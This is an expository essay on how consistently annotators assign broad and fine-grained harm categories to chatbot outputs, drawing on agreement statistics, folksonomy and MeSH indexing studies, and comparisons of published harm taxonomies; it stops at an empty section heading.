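# Agreement among Independent Annotators on Broad and Fine-Grained Harm Categories

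## What is being compared, and how agreement is measured

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators or raters, to read what users ask and what the chatbots answer. Annotators label each item as safe or unsafe, and often by kind of harm. These labels are used to train filters that block harmful content and to check how chatbots behave. When several annotators label the same item independently, their labels sometimes differ. A common view is that annotators agree on broad categories but not on narrow ones.

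Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help getting a loan back from a former colleague. The chatbot drafts a message hinting that the colleague's new employer may hear about his drinking if he does not pay by Friday. Three annotators, working independently, all mark the response unsafe, but each chooses a different kind of harm: harassment, non-violent crime (since the message comes close to blackmail), and violation of privacy. The question is how often annotators agree that a response is unsafe but disagree on the kind of harm, and what conclusions can be drawn from their labels when this happens.

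Real cases are similar. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a set of Arabic prompts for testing safety filters, annotators split between Bullying and Harming Others over a prompt about pushing a colleague on the stairs or hitting him. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reports that annotators Filed conversations under Financial Harm that also belonged under Non-Violent Crime. The scheme allowed several labels per conversation, but the annotators picked one, as if the categories were mutually exclusive. The three people who read the loan message may not disagree either, since each might accept the other two labels if offered them.

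### Free tags and fixed lists

People who label items can choose their own words or pick from a prescribed list. Vander Wal (2007), in *Folksonomy Coinage and Definition*, dates the word "folksonomy" to a July 2004 mailing-list exchange about Flickr and Del.icio.us, sites whose users attached their own words to photographs and web bookmarks. He used it to mean tagging items for one's own later retrieval, usually where other people could see the tags. Researchers now use the word for all the tags produced when many people label items freely.

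A taxonomy is a prescribed list of categories, usually in levels that run from broad to narrow. *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, Golder and Huberman's early study of Del.icio.us, contrasts taxonomies with free tagging, using the example of an article about the cats of Africa. Someone filing it in folders has to decide whether Africa or cats comes first, and a later search in the wrong folder will miss it. With tags, the article can carry both words, as well as "animal" and "cheetah". Some apparent disagreement about harm may come from having to make a choice that a strict taxonomy requires and free tagging does not.

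Golder and Huberman also point out that people name the same thing at different levels of detail. Most people say "dog" where a dog expert says "beagle". Two taggers who use those words agree on what the animal is, but a simple comparison of their tags shows a mismatch. The author of a taxonomy sets its levels. Free tags have no explicit levels, but Tibély, Pollner and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting tag hierarchies*, assume that users have some in mind (a poodle is a special case of a dog) and try to infer them from which tags appear on the same items.

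A harm taxonomy is a fixed list of kinds of harmful content. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, sorts twelve narrow categories under five broad ones. Pity and erasure, for instance, both fall under representational harms. "Top level" can mean either these five categories or the broader division between harmful and safe. The difference matters because annotators can agree that a response is harmful but disagree about which broad category it belongs to.

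People can therefore agree or disagree about which categories to use and about which items belong in them. A researcher can measure the first by having each person write a taxonomy alone and comparing the lists, and the second by giving everyone the same list and items and comparing where they put each item. Neither result determines the other. Two people might write identical lists but put the loan message in different categories. After an afternoon's training, two annotators might also apply a list the same way even if neither would ever have written it.

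A few projects have collected free text alongside fixed labels. *AEGIS* (2024), a project on filtering unsafe content, gave annotators a fixed list of categories plus an "Other" option where they could write their own. Their answers yielded at least nine more categories, each with few examples. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-made images, annotators used open comments to describe harms that the taxonomy did not cover. An agreement score that covers only the fixed labels leaves out these responses.

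### Whether, what kind, and how bad

"Harm label" can refer to three judgments: whether an item is harmful, what kind of harm it involves, and how severe the harm is. Published figures do not always show which judgment the annotators made. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), annotators decided only whether a response was unsafe. The seven hazard categories came with the prompts, so a result for "hate" does not reflect any annotator's judgment that a response was hateful.

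Whether a prompt is safe and what kind of harm it concerns are partly separate questions. Three of the seven categories in *ArabicDialectSafety*, including self-harm, contain both safe and unsafe prompts, so an annotator who has identified the topic must still decide whether the prompt is safe. Agreement was 0.88 on safe versus unsafe and 0.81 on the category, which fits the common view that annotators agree more on broad labels than on narrow ones. But the gap is modest, and agreement on individual categories ranged from 0.72 for harassment to 0.89 for adult content, so some narrow categories are evidently easy to agree on.

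Kim and colleagues had the same four annotators rate the same 175 prompts on several questions, so only the question varied. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators reached 0.86 on which type of disability a prompt concerned, 0.63 on how harmful it was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 on three ratings of severity. The 0.86 does not show that people agree on kinds of harm, because type of disability is a topic. The severity ratings covered how urgently someone should respond, what the legal consequences are, and how much harm a person suffers. These were rated separately because dangerous physical advice may break no law, and denying someone a vote may put nobody in immediate danger.

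Two raters can also see a response as equally bad and still give it different severity scores, such as 2 and 4. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, model each rater as having private thresholds, so that a rater gives a 3 once the severity they perceive passes their own threshold for a 3. Something like this seems to have happened with the disability prompts, where the annotators' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order.

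### From raw agreement to kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. In the table below, two annotators each label 100 responses. The numbers come from a worked example in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), which applies them to two types of utterance in a dialogue.

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
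|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: safe | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The annotators match on 20 + 50 items, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that would occur if neither had read anything. A calls 30 per cent of the responses unsafe and B calls 40 per cent unsafe. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "unsafe" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the items and both would say "safe" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, which makes 0.54 in all. Chance-corrected agreement is the part of the remaining room that the annotators actually filled:

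(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The correction also accounts for the number of categories, since two people who choose evenly at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three.

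Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a harm category has low prevalence, meaning that a small share of items belong to it. If 95 per cent of items are safe and two annotators label at random at that rate, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of items on average, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than guessing.

Fleiss's kappa handles three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that match, averaged over the items, and expected agreement is calculated from everyone's labels pooled together. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an LLM judge (a large language model used as an annotator) labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs as harmful or not. All three gave the same label on 948 of them, or 90.29 per cent, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.72 because it corrects for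 chance. The three had marked 161, 103 and 163 pairs as harmful, about 14 per cent of all their labels, and at that rate chance alone yields agreement of 0.766. Correcting the observed pairwise agreement of 0.935 for this gives 0.72.

The same study prefers Randolph's kappa, which treats every label as equally likely by chance and comes to 0.87 on these data. This assumes that an annotator labelling by chance would call half the pairs harmful, which is odd for a collection where the actual annotators did so about one time in seven. Artstein and Poesio criticise the equal-likelihood assumption on similar grounds, arguing that even if nobody knows the distribution of labels in advance, it can be estimated afterwards. The 0.72 seems the fairer figure. If one study reports 0.87 and another 0.72, the difference may come from the formulas rather than from how much the annotators agreed.

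Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that it works for any number of annotators, allows for items that some of them skipped, and can treat labels as unordered names or as steps on a scale. With two annotators and unordered labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls the two equivalent. For the table above, alpha is 0.344 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348, because alpha pools the annotators' labels while Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's own rate. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) criticizes Cohen's kappa for this, because annotators who differ in how readily they say "unsafe" have a lower expected agreement, which raises their score, though the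 effect here is trivial.

Whether a scale has an order makes a much larger difference. Hayes and Krippendorff report a study in which five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, using a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.76 when a one-step difference counted as a small disagreement and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same. Severity ratings can be given partial credit for near misses in this way, but kinds of harm, such as harassment and blackmail, have no order that would allow it. A severity alpha that includes partial credit is therefore not fairly comparable with a category alpha.

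Agreement also depends on which items are chosen. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately used borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier (a model that marks content as safe or unsafe) had got wrong. Annotators rated the prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and their disagreements were typically by one step. When the ratings were reduced to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55, which would be poor for ordinary traffic. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted.

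### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, which is whether other annotators, working separately from the same instructions, would produce the same labels. They don't measure validity, which is whether the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers of one event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators told to label only the chatbot's response sometimes label the whole exchange, including the user's request. If every annotator did this, they would all wrongly label a polite refusal of a vile request "unsafe", with perfect agreement.

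How to interpret low agreement is more contentious. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity, and reason that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Oesterling and colleagues allow that annotators may disagree because they hold different views about what is harmful, as well as because they misread the task or the written policy is vague. Better training would be the wrong remedy for such differences in view.

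How to interpret disagreement depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Mishra and colleagues distinguish expert raters, who apply set rules, from crowd raters, who report their own perceptions. If two experts disagree on a case that the rules settle, at least one of them is wrong, but two crowd raters can disagree while both reporting accurately, so the spread in their ratings is part of the result.

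### The argument from tags to safety labels

The case for trusting broad safety labels over narrow ones has five premises:

1. People who tag items independently agree at the top of the hierarchy and differ further down.
2. Harm taxonomies that different organisations write show the same pattern.
3. So do annotators who apply a single taxonomy to the same items.
4. Low agreement makes a label unreliable.
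5. Unreliable labels damage the classifiers that developers train on them and the audits that rely on them.

Work such as *Comparing the hierarchy of author given tags and repository given tags* (Tibély, Pollner and Palla, 2015), which analysed keywords on scientific papers, supports the first premise but not the later ones. Tagging studies and comparisons of taxonomies are about which categories people create. The claim about annotators is about how they assign items to existing categories, so it needs separate evidence.

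The fourth premise is true almost by definition if "unreliable" means that other annotators would not reproduce the label. But a label can be unreliable in this sense without being wrong. For example, the three kind-of-harm labels on the loan message all differ from one another, yet all three may be correct.

Disagreement among annotators can do damage because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, annotations label training data, supply the reward signal during training and make evaluation possible. The amount of damage depends on which judgment the user of the labels needs. A filter that blocks everything unsafe would stop the loan message whichever category it was given, but a company that publishes a count of harassing responses would report one more or one fewer depending on which of the three annotators labeled the message.

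## What studies of tag hierarchies found

The first premise is that people who tag independently agree at the top of a hierarchy and differ further down. It rests mainly on a study by Tibély and colleagues of Web of Science, a database of scientific papers. The study covers 35,371,214 papers dated between 1975 and 2011, which have three types of tags. The broadest are five headings: Arts & Humanities, Life Sciences & Biomedicine, Physical Sciences, Social Sciences, and Multidisciplinary Science & Technology. Below these are 251 categories, such as "Chemistry, Analytical". The rest are keywords, often very narrow, such as "Zygapophyseal arthritis", a disease of the small joints of the spine.

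Authors supplied 6,891,089 different keywords for their own papers, and Web of Science added 2,245,143. The two sets have 883,836 keywords in common, which is 39 per cent of the Web of Science set and 13 per cent of the authors' set. Web of Science does not record which tags fall under which, so Tibély and colleagues inferred this. They built one hierarchy from the headings, categories and author keywords, and another from the same headings and categories with the Web of Science keywords instead. They found the two hierarchies much alike at the top and very different lower down.

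### Inferring a hierarchy from flat tags

Tibély and colleagues described the method in their earlier paper on extracting tag hierarchies. The method uses only counts of how often tags appear together, not the meanings of the words.

The algorithm first looks for pairs of tags that appear together more often than expected by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs carry the tag "dog" and 20 carry "poodle". If the tags were assigned at random, about 2 photographs would carry both. If 18 do, the excess is 16, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the random count, about 1.3 here, gives a z-score of 12. The earlier paper drops links with a z-score under 10, except where one tag appears on more than half of the other's items.

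Next the algorithm ranks the tags by eigenvector centrality, which is high for a tag that shares items with many other high-ranking tags. "Animal" will usually outrank "dog", which will outrank "poodle".

The algorithm then gives each tag a parent from among the higher-ranked tags, starting with the lowest-ranked tag and working up. When several tags qualify, it adds up each candidate's z-scores with the child and with everything already below the child, and picks the candidate with the highest total. Suppose "dog" has "poodle" and "beagle" under it, and the candidates are "animal" and "park". If "park" has a z-score of 15 with "dog" but only 2 and 3 with the two breeds, its total is 20. If "animal" has 12 with "dog" and 11 and 13 with the breeds, its total is 36, so it becomes the parent. The Web of Science version also allows extra parents whose own link to the child is at least as strong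 as the first parent's, so in that version "park" would become a second parent of "dog".

Given 25,441 Flickr tags, the method placed "snake", "lizard", "alligator" and "turtle" under "reptile", and "alligator snapping turtle" under "turtle". It also produced a separate branch of Latin species names under "reptile", so Latin and English tags for the same animal can end up in different branches.

### Measuring how alike two hierarchies are

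To compare two hierarchies, Tibély and colleagues take each tag in turn and look at its descendants, meaning everything below it at any depth. The more descendants a tag keeps from one hierarchy to the other, the higher the score. If D₁ and D₂ are a tag's descendants in the two hierarchies, N is the number of tags and the sums run over all tags, the similarity is

−2 Σ |D₁ ∩ D₂| ln[ (N − 1) |D₁ ∩ D₂| / (|D₁| |D₂|) ] / ( Σ |D₁| ln[ |D₁| / (N − 1) ] + Σ |D₂| ln[ |D₂| / (N − 1) ] )

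It equals 1 for identical hierarchies and 0 when the descendants overlap no more than they would by chance.

In an example tree of seven tags, the root R has two children, A and B, with leaves a1 and a2 under A and b1 and b2 under B. Only A and B count, because R always has the other six tags below it, which makes its logarithm zero, and the leaves have no descendants. If the two hierarchies are identical, A and B each contribute 2 ln 3 to the sum in the numerator, and the similarity is 8 ln 3 / 8 ln 3 = 1. If a2 and b1 swap places in the second hierarchy, A and B each keep one of their two descendants and contribute only ln 1.5. The similarity falls to 4 ln 1.5 / 8 ln 3, or about 0.18, although four of the six links between parent and child are unchanged. If only a2 moves, from A to B, the similarity is 0.60.

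In larger trees, the effect of a change depends heavily on its position. Tibély and colleagues randomly reattached some of the links in a tree of 1,023 tags and compared the result with the original. Changes at the top reduced the similarity sharply, while the same number of changes at the bottom reduced it only slightly.

They therefore also use a linearised score, which is easier to interpret. To calculate it, they reattach links at random until the similarity falls to the observed value, then report the share of links left untouched. Linearised scores are much higher than plain ones. In a test on protein functions, a plain similarity of 0.35 corresponded to a linearised score of 0.78. The Web of Science results are linearised, so they are not comparable with the 0.18 for the small tree.

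### What 0.89 and 0.03 mean

The two hierarchies had a linearised similarity of 0.03 across the headings, the categories and all the keywords they had in common, about as low as if 97 per cent of the links had been reattached at random. The tag "vegetation response", for example, had related tags below it in both, but different ones. The similarity was 0.89 for the 256 headings and categories alone. Four of the five headings were the main roots in both hierarchies, with at least 99.8 per cent of all tags below them, and Multidisciplinary Science & Technology was under Physical Sciences. A few categories had different links in the two versions. Hematology, for instance, was linked to Transplantation only in the version with author keywords, and Neurosciences had more categories below it in the other.

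Authors did not choose the broad tags, although this result looks like the pattern in the premise. The repository assigned the headings and categories, and both hierarchies used them, so an author who would have divided science into three headings, or nine, could not show this. The counts of how often each category appears with each heading were also the same in both hierarchies, because they came from the same labels on the same papers. Only the keywords could make the upper parts of the two hierarchies differ.

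Tibély and colleagues point out that a tag's position depends heavily on the tags below it, so two different sets of keywords could have produced different top levels. They mostly did not, and the 0.89 shows that the relations among a given set of broad tags stay largely the same when the narrow tags below them change. The study has no data on whether people working alone would come up with the same broad tags.

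The 0.03 is also weak evidence of disagreement, because the repository meant its keywords to complement the authors' rather than repeat them. Tibély and colleagues say the low score fits this aim. Only the authors were independent individuals, and they tagged their own papers, so the data contain no case of two outsiders choosing keywords for the same paper without seeing each other's.

Some of the difference may also come from the algorithm. In the test on protein functions, where biologists already have an agreed hierarchy, the version closest to the one in the Web of Science study recovered 20 per cent of the links exactly, and its linearised score was 0.75. Tibély and colleagues read such a gap between the two measures as a sign that links near the top are more accurate than those near the bottom. On artificial data the same version did much better, with a linearised score of 0.97 even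 on the harder of two tests. Splitting the author-tagged papers into two random halves and building a hierarchy from each would help test the algorithm's effect, but the Web of Science study does not include this comparison. If the halves also disagreed near the bottom, the keywords' origin would explain less of the 0.03.

### Newspapers that chose their own top tags

Tibély, Sousa-Rodrigues and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the hierarchy of keywords in on-line news portals*, applied an improved version of the algorithm to Spiegel Online, The Guardian, The New York Times and The Australian. No outside body had given these sites a common set of headings, and this time the hierarchies differed at the top as well.

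The Guardian's tags formed four trees, under "UK news", "World news", "Culture" and "Sport", which correspond to the menu on its website. Most of Spiegel's tags fell under "World", "Europe" and "Germany". The New York Times's tags formed 31 separate trees. "Basketball", "Baseball" and "Football" each headed one, with no general sport tag above them, although a "sports" tag appeared on five articles. The newspaper had no world tag, and its tags for foreign countries were spread over four branches. The Australian's tags formed about 300 fragments even after the researchers had removed the rarest tags, and the largest fragment held less than a tenth of the tags.

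Differences in wording account for part of this. The Australian had about 79,000 tags for 31,501 articles, including several versions of Barack Obama's name. But the researchers matched tags by meaning before comparing two newspapers, so that The Guardian's "Fossil fuels" counted as the same tag as The New York Times's "Oil (Petroleum) and Gasoline". Spiegel and The Guardian were the most alike, and The Australian still resembled none of the others. Tibély and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared each site's ranking of tags with the number of hits in Google News, since the tags near the top of a well-ordered hierarchy should be common words. Spiegel's ranking put 19 per cent of tag pairs in the opposite order, The Guardian's 21 per cent, The New York Times's 31 per cent and The Australian's 44 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that random tagging would give.

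These newspapers also cover different things for different readers, so the comparison does not measure disagreement about the same articles. Editors at The New York Times surely know that baseball is a sport, but they seem to have had no use for the tag. A missing broad category may mean only that its absence caused no trouble, and people who never wrote it down might readily accept it if offered. Organisations that publish harm taxonomies are in much the same position, since each writes its own top level.

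The algorithm also makes mistakes when a top tag is missing. The New York Times had no general tag for foreign affairs, so the algorithm put "Middle East and North Africa Unrest (2010-)" in that position, and "Environment" ended up under "Iran". Even so, Tibély and colleagues found that the upper parts of the hierarchies were generally much better than the lower parts, and explain that the algorithm has far more information at the top. Broad tags appear on thousands of items and narrow ones on only a handful, so an algorithm that relies on this information will tend to find more stable structure at the top even if people apply broad tags no more consistently than narrow ones.

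### Individuals choosing their own words

In all of these studies an algorithm built the hierarchy from many people's tags. Some Flickr users built small hierarchies themselves, by grouping photographs into albums called sets and sets into collections. In *Growing a Tree in the Forest*, Plangprasopchok, Lerman and Getoor (2010) studied 21,792 of these users. Only a few of the 433 who had made an "animal" collection had the same sets inside it, such as bird, cat, dog or insect.

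This comes closer to the premise, because here individuals chose both the broad label and the narrow ones. But the researchers selected only people who had already used the word "animal", which guaranteed agreement on the broad label. Those 433 people are also only 2 per cent of the users in the data. People also photograph different things, so someone with no cat has no reason to make a cat set.

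Users sometimes disagreed about which of two labels was broader. Plangprasopchok and colleagues describe a conflict in which one user has a "travel" collection containing a "china" set, while another has a "china" collection with sets for travel, people and food. Some people use "bug" for any pest and put insects under it, while others treat bugs as one kind of insect. Only 600 users, fewer than 3 per cent, made hierarchies with more than one level of collections, so most users had little hierarchy to compare.

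When people name things freely, they often choose different words even for the same object. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously used for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognised only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time in many common situations. Durusau, who blogs about information retrieval, quotes the paper's remedy, which was to store many alternative words for each object and which raised success rates in tests by a factor of three to five. This remedy could work only because people who used different words often wanted the same thing, so a difference in wording is weak evidence that people's categories differ.

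*The Wisdom of the Few?* (Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2015) summarises psychological research in which people converge on words of middling generality. Most people say "dog" rather than "mammal" or "beagle". When people choose their own words, then, agreement should be highest somewhere in the middle of the hierarchy rather than at the top.

Lorince and colleagues also studied tagging on Flickr, the bookmarking site Delicious and the music site Last.fm. They compared the heaviest taggers, who did half of all the tagging, with everyone else. The heaviest taggers made up less than 1 per cent of taggers on Last.fm and about 4 per cent on Delicious. The two groups shared a core of popular tags, 57 on Delicious, 224 on Last.fm and 333 on Flickr, but differed in their many rare tags. Popular tags are not necessarily broad, so this result does not show that taggers agree on broad tags and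 disagree on narrow ones. On Flickr, both groups' ten most popular tags included "2005", "japan" and "wedding", which would not make a sensible top level for a hierarchy.

Taggers on these sites were also less independent than they look. Delicious and Last.fm both showed users the five most popular tags for an item as they tagged it, and Last.fm let them browse all the others. This should push people towards the same tags, but the effect cannot be simple, because the two groups agreed less about the same items on Last.fm than on Delicious. Flickr did not suggest tags, but its users tagged their own photographs, so its data cannot show whether two people agree about the same item.

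*Emergence of Consensus and Shared Vocabularies in Collaborative Tagging Systems* (Robu, Halpin and Shepherd, 2009) tracked 500 heavily tagged web pages on Delicious, each with about 2,000 taggers. The relative frequencies of the 25 most popular tags on each page settled, often within a few months. The researchers also found an unexplained drop in use after about the seventh tag. They thought the site's suggestions might be responsible but had no control group to check. Settled frequencies are also compatible with lasting disagreement. If 60 per cent of users tag a page "politics" and 40 per cent tag it "economics" year after year, the distribution is stable even though many pairs of users differ.

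### Professional indexers with one vocabulary

The closest parallel to annotators with a fixed harm taxonomy comes from medical libraries. For decades, trained indexers read each article in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles, and labelled it from a controlled vocabulary called MeSH. In 2015, MeSH had 27,455 headings and 83 subheadings that narrow them, as when "Lung/abnormalities" narrows "Lung" (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017, *12 years on*).

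Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 articles that indexers had labelled twice and compared the two sets of terms. Their measure divides the number of terms in both sets by the number of different terms in either. If two indexers list ten terms each and six match, there are fourteen different terms and the score is 6/14, or 43 per cent. This is a strict measure, since two lists of equal length that score 48 per cent share about 65 per cent of their terms. The table gives their results, as listed in *12 years on*.

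| Type of term | Example | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Check tags (species, sex, age group and similar) | Male | 74.7% |
| Places | Paris | 56.6% |
| Other main headings | Lung | 48.2% |
| All of these together | | 55.4% |

Here, indexers agreed more on the broad labels. They applied check tags, which sort articles into a few large groups, far more consistently than ordinary headings. Adding a subheading to a heading lowered consistency further. The indexers were professionals with the same training and the same list of labels, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain these results.

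Check tags differ from ordinary headings in more than breadth, though. Indexers must consider every check tag for each article, whereas they have to think of an ordinary heading from among thousands. The percentages are also not corrected for chance, which raises agreement far more on a common tag such as "Humans" than on a rare disease, so a chance-corrected score might show a smaller gap.

Place names fit the premise less well, because "Paris" is a narrow term, yet indexers were more consistent on places than on other main headings. How definite a term is may matter as much as how broad it is. In Funk and Reid's data, terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals appeared more often than expected in articles with high consistency, while terms for psychology and health care appeared more often in those with low consistency. Indexers also agreed more about an article's central concepts than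 about side issues. On this evidence, I expect annotators to agree more on a harm category with a clear boundary than on an equally broad but vague one.

Later work on accuracy found a similar pattern. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) reports that human indexers missed only about 3 per cent of randomised controlled trials and wrongly gave that label to about 5 per cent of articles. Of the articles labelled as adaptive clinical trials, whose design changes as results come in, 46.7 per cent did not have that design. Both are narrow kinds of clinical trial, but the first is much more familiar and easier to recognise. Experts checked the articles to find these error rates, which do not show how often two indexers would have agreed. Newer MEDLINE records cannot show this either, because software now does much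 of the indexing. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports deficiencies in 47 per cent of the software-indexed records examined.

Some of the disagreement that Funk and Reid recorded on narrow terms may be between indexers who agreed on the broader one, a distinction that matters for harm labels. MEDLINE indexers choose the most specific term that applies and leave the broader ones unstated. If one indexer writes "Autobiography" and another writes "Biography", an exact-match score counts this as complete disagreement, even though MeSH treats every autobiography as a biography. Smalheiser and colleagues argue that such a slip is minor, or no error at all, and recommend measures that, unlike Funk and Reid's percentages, give credit for a shared broader category.

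## How far independently written harm taxonomies match

If the second premise is right, organisations that write lists of harms separately should arrive at much the same broad headings but subdivide them differently. In this section, "top level" means the broadest headings in a list, not the division between safe and unsafe.

Headings vary considerably across four harm taxonomies. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020) sorts harmful online posts into hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm, and exploitation. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) uses six headings for videos: information, hate and harassment, addictive, clickbait, sexual, and physical harms. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* lists 13 hazards for chatbots, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and elections. *AI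 Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) identifies 314 distinct risks from a line-by-line reading of 16 company policies and eight government ones. It groups these risks into 45 categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

Hate comes closest to a shared heading, appearing at the top level of three lists and one level down in the fourth. Self-harm has its own heading in two lists, but Jo and colleagues count it as a physical harm, and AIR 2024 lists it under content safety. Most of the other headings have no counterpart at the same level.

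Harm taxonomies from 2026 do not use the same top-level categories either. *ArabicDialectSafety* and *DisaBench* have quite different headings, though partly because *DisaBench* covers only disability.

### Misinformation and the sexual exploitation of children

The table shows which heading covers each of three harms.

| List | Misinformation | Sexual exploitation of children | Scams |
|---|---|---|---|
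| Banko and colleagues | Ideological harm | Exploitation | Exploitation |
| MLCommons v0.5 | No single heading | Child sexual exploitation | Non-violent crimes |
| AIR 2024 | Societal risks (as deception) | Content safety risks | Societal risks |
| Jo and colleagues | Information harms | No category names children; sexual harms is the nearest | Clickbait harms |

Banko and colleagues group misinformation with terrorism and organised crime because they see all three as spreading beliefs that may damage society over time. Jo and colleagues give it its own heading. The MLCommons group divides it by what the falsehood damages, so a wrong polling date belongs under Elections, a false accusation under Defamation, and a claim that a dangerous pill is safe under Specialized Advice. A claim that the moon landing was staged, which Jo and colleagues list as an information harm, has no obvious place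 among the 13 MLCommons hazards.

In an appendix, the MLCommons group also compared its list with 17 others. The lists disagree in their broad categories about misinformation. Only four of the 17 have a category named for it, and one of them, a survey called *Trustworthy LLMs*, puts it under "Reliability" with hallucination and inconsistency, as a fault in the model rather than misuse by a person.

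The lists also place the sexual exploitation of children differently, even though it is illegal in most countries. Of the 17 lists in the appendix, six have a heading for harm to children, three cover this exploitation under crime, four cover it under toxicity, and four have no corresponding category. Those last four are all commercial safety filters, and each has a category for sexual content that may catch some of the same material.

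Company policies are more uniform. Of the 13 sets in AIR 2024, all but Baidu's name child sexual abuse material. People who write rules for AI models therefore mostly agree that this category should exist, but taxonomies put it under different broad headings. This is the reverse of the premise that broad categories are more stable than narrow ones.

The MLCommons group concluded that the 17 lists overlap substantially with its own. Most of the lists cover most of the hazards, though not necessarily under matching headings. One list, *SafetyBench*, has an "Illegal Activities" category that the group matches in its appendix to five of the seven hazards compared, from child sexual exploitation to chemical weapons. The group notes that such broad categories make test results hard to interpret.

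### Where company policies agree

The lower levels of AIR 2024 give the best support for the premise that agreement is higher on broad harm categories than on specific ones. All 13 sets of company policies mention harassment, one of the 45 categories, but no company's policies name more than six of the 11 specific forms listed under it, which include bullying, threats, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). AIR 2024 warns that policies may match on broad categories but not on the specific risks inside them.

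Some of this broad agreement, however, comes from the researchers, who built the 45 categories by grouping rules that seemed similar. The category "Celebrating Suffering", which 12 of the 13 sets of policies mention, covers Cohere's ban on belittling victims or violent events, Mistral's ban on denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek's and Baidu's bans on glorifying wars of aggression. These companies count as agreeing because the researchers put their rules under one heading. The stricter the grouping, the less agreement they would have found. The broad tags in the Web of Science study raised the same problem.

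Contrary to the premise, AIR 2024 also reports that the rules of the European Union, the United States and China overlap even at the finest level. On automated decisions, for example, all three mention biased algorithms, a lack of human oversight and the risk of error. But the European and American texts mostly stay at the level of the 45 categories, according to the paper, so they have few chances to differ in finer detail.

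Other differences between policies reflect products and laws more than ideas about harm. Stability AI, which makes image generators, is the only company whose policy specifically covers non-consensual nudity. Rules against subverting state authority appear mainly in Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies. No company's policy mentions harm to workers' rights, although the 2023 US executive order did.

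### Content, intent, effect and victim

The top levels of harm taxonomies differ largely because researchers divide harms by different features, so they can agree on the facts of a case and how bad it is but still label it differently. Suppose a video promises viewers $800 in five minutes if they enter their bank details. Jo and colleagues would call it clickbait, because the exaggerated promise is visible in the video. Banko and colleagues would call it exploitation, because its maker wants to profit by harming others. In the MLCommons list it is a non-violent crime, because fraud is illegal. Scheuerman and colleagues, whose four headings Jo and colleagues quote, would call it a financial harm, because of what happens to the victim.

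Jo and colleagues criticise earlier lists for mixing such principles. They argue that insults and violence describe content, while scams depend on intent and emotional harm is an effect. They set out to use only what an observer can see or hear in a video, but their own list does not quite do this. "Addictive harms" is named after an effect on viewers, and the definition of clickbait titles refers to an intention to attract clicks. An annotator also cannot tell from a video alone whether a medical claim in it is false.

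Banko and colleagues also openly mix principles. They prefer to sort abuse by its target, which works for insults and threats. Misinformation often has no clear target, so they define it by topic, and they define exploitation by what the perpetrator hopes to gain. They treat child sexual abuse material as a separate type because platforms in most countries must report it to the police, whereas an insult that uses sexual words rarely has legal consequences.

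The choice of principle also affects which harms are grouped together. The MLCommons group divides crimes first by whether they are sexual and then by the victim's age. Sexual abuse of a child therefore has its own heading, while beating a child is classed as a violent crime and child labour as a non-violent one. A taxonomy organised first by victim would put all three under harm to children, as some of the 17 lists in the appendix appear to do.

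Different top-level categories in two taxonomies are therefore weak evidence that their authors disagree about harm. The problem is similar to choosing whether to file an article on African cats under "Africa" or "cats". Banko and colleagues and Jo and colleagues reduce the problem by allowing several categories for one item. The MLCommons group tried to make its categories mutually exclusive, but was considering a tagging system for later versions.

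### Lists with common sources

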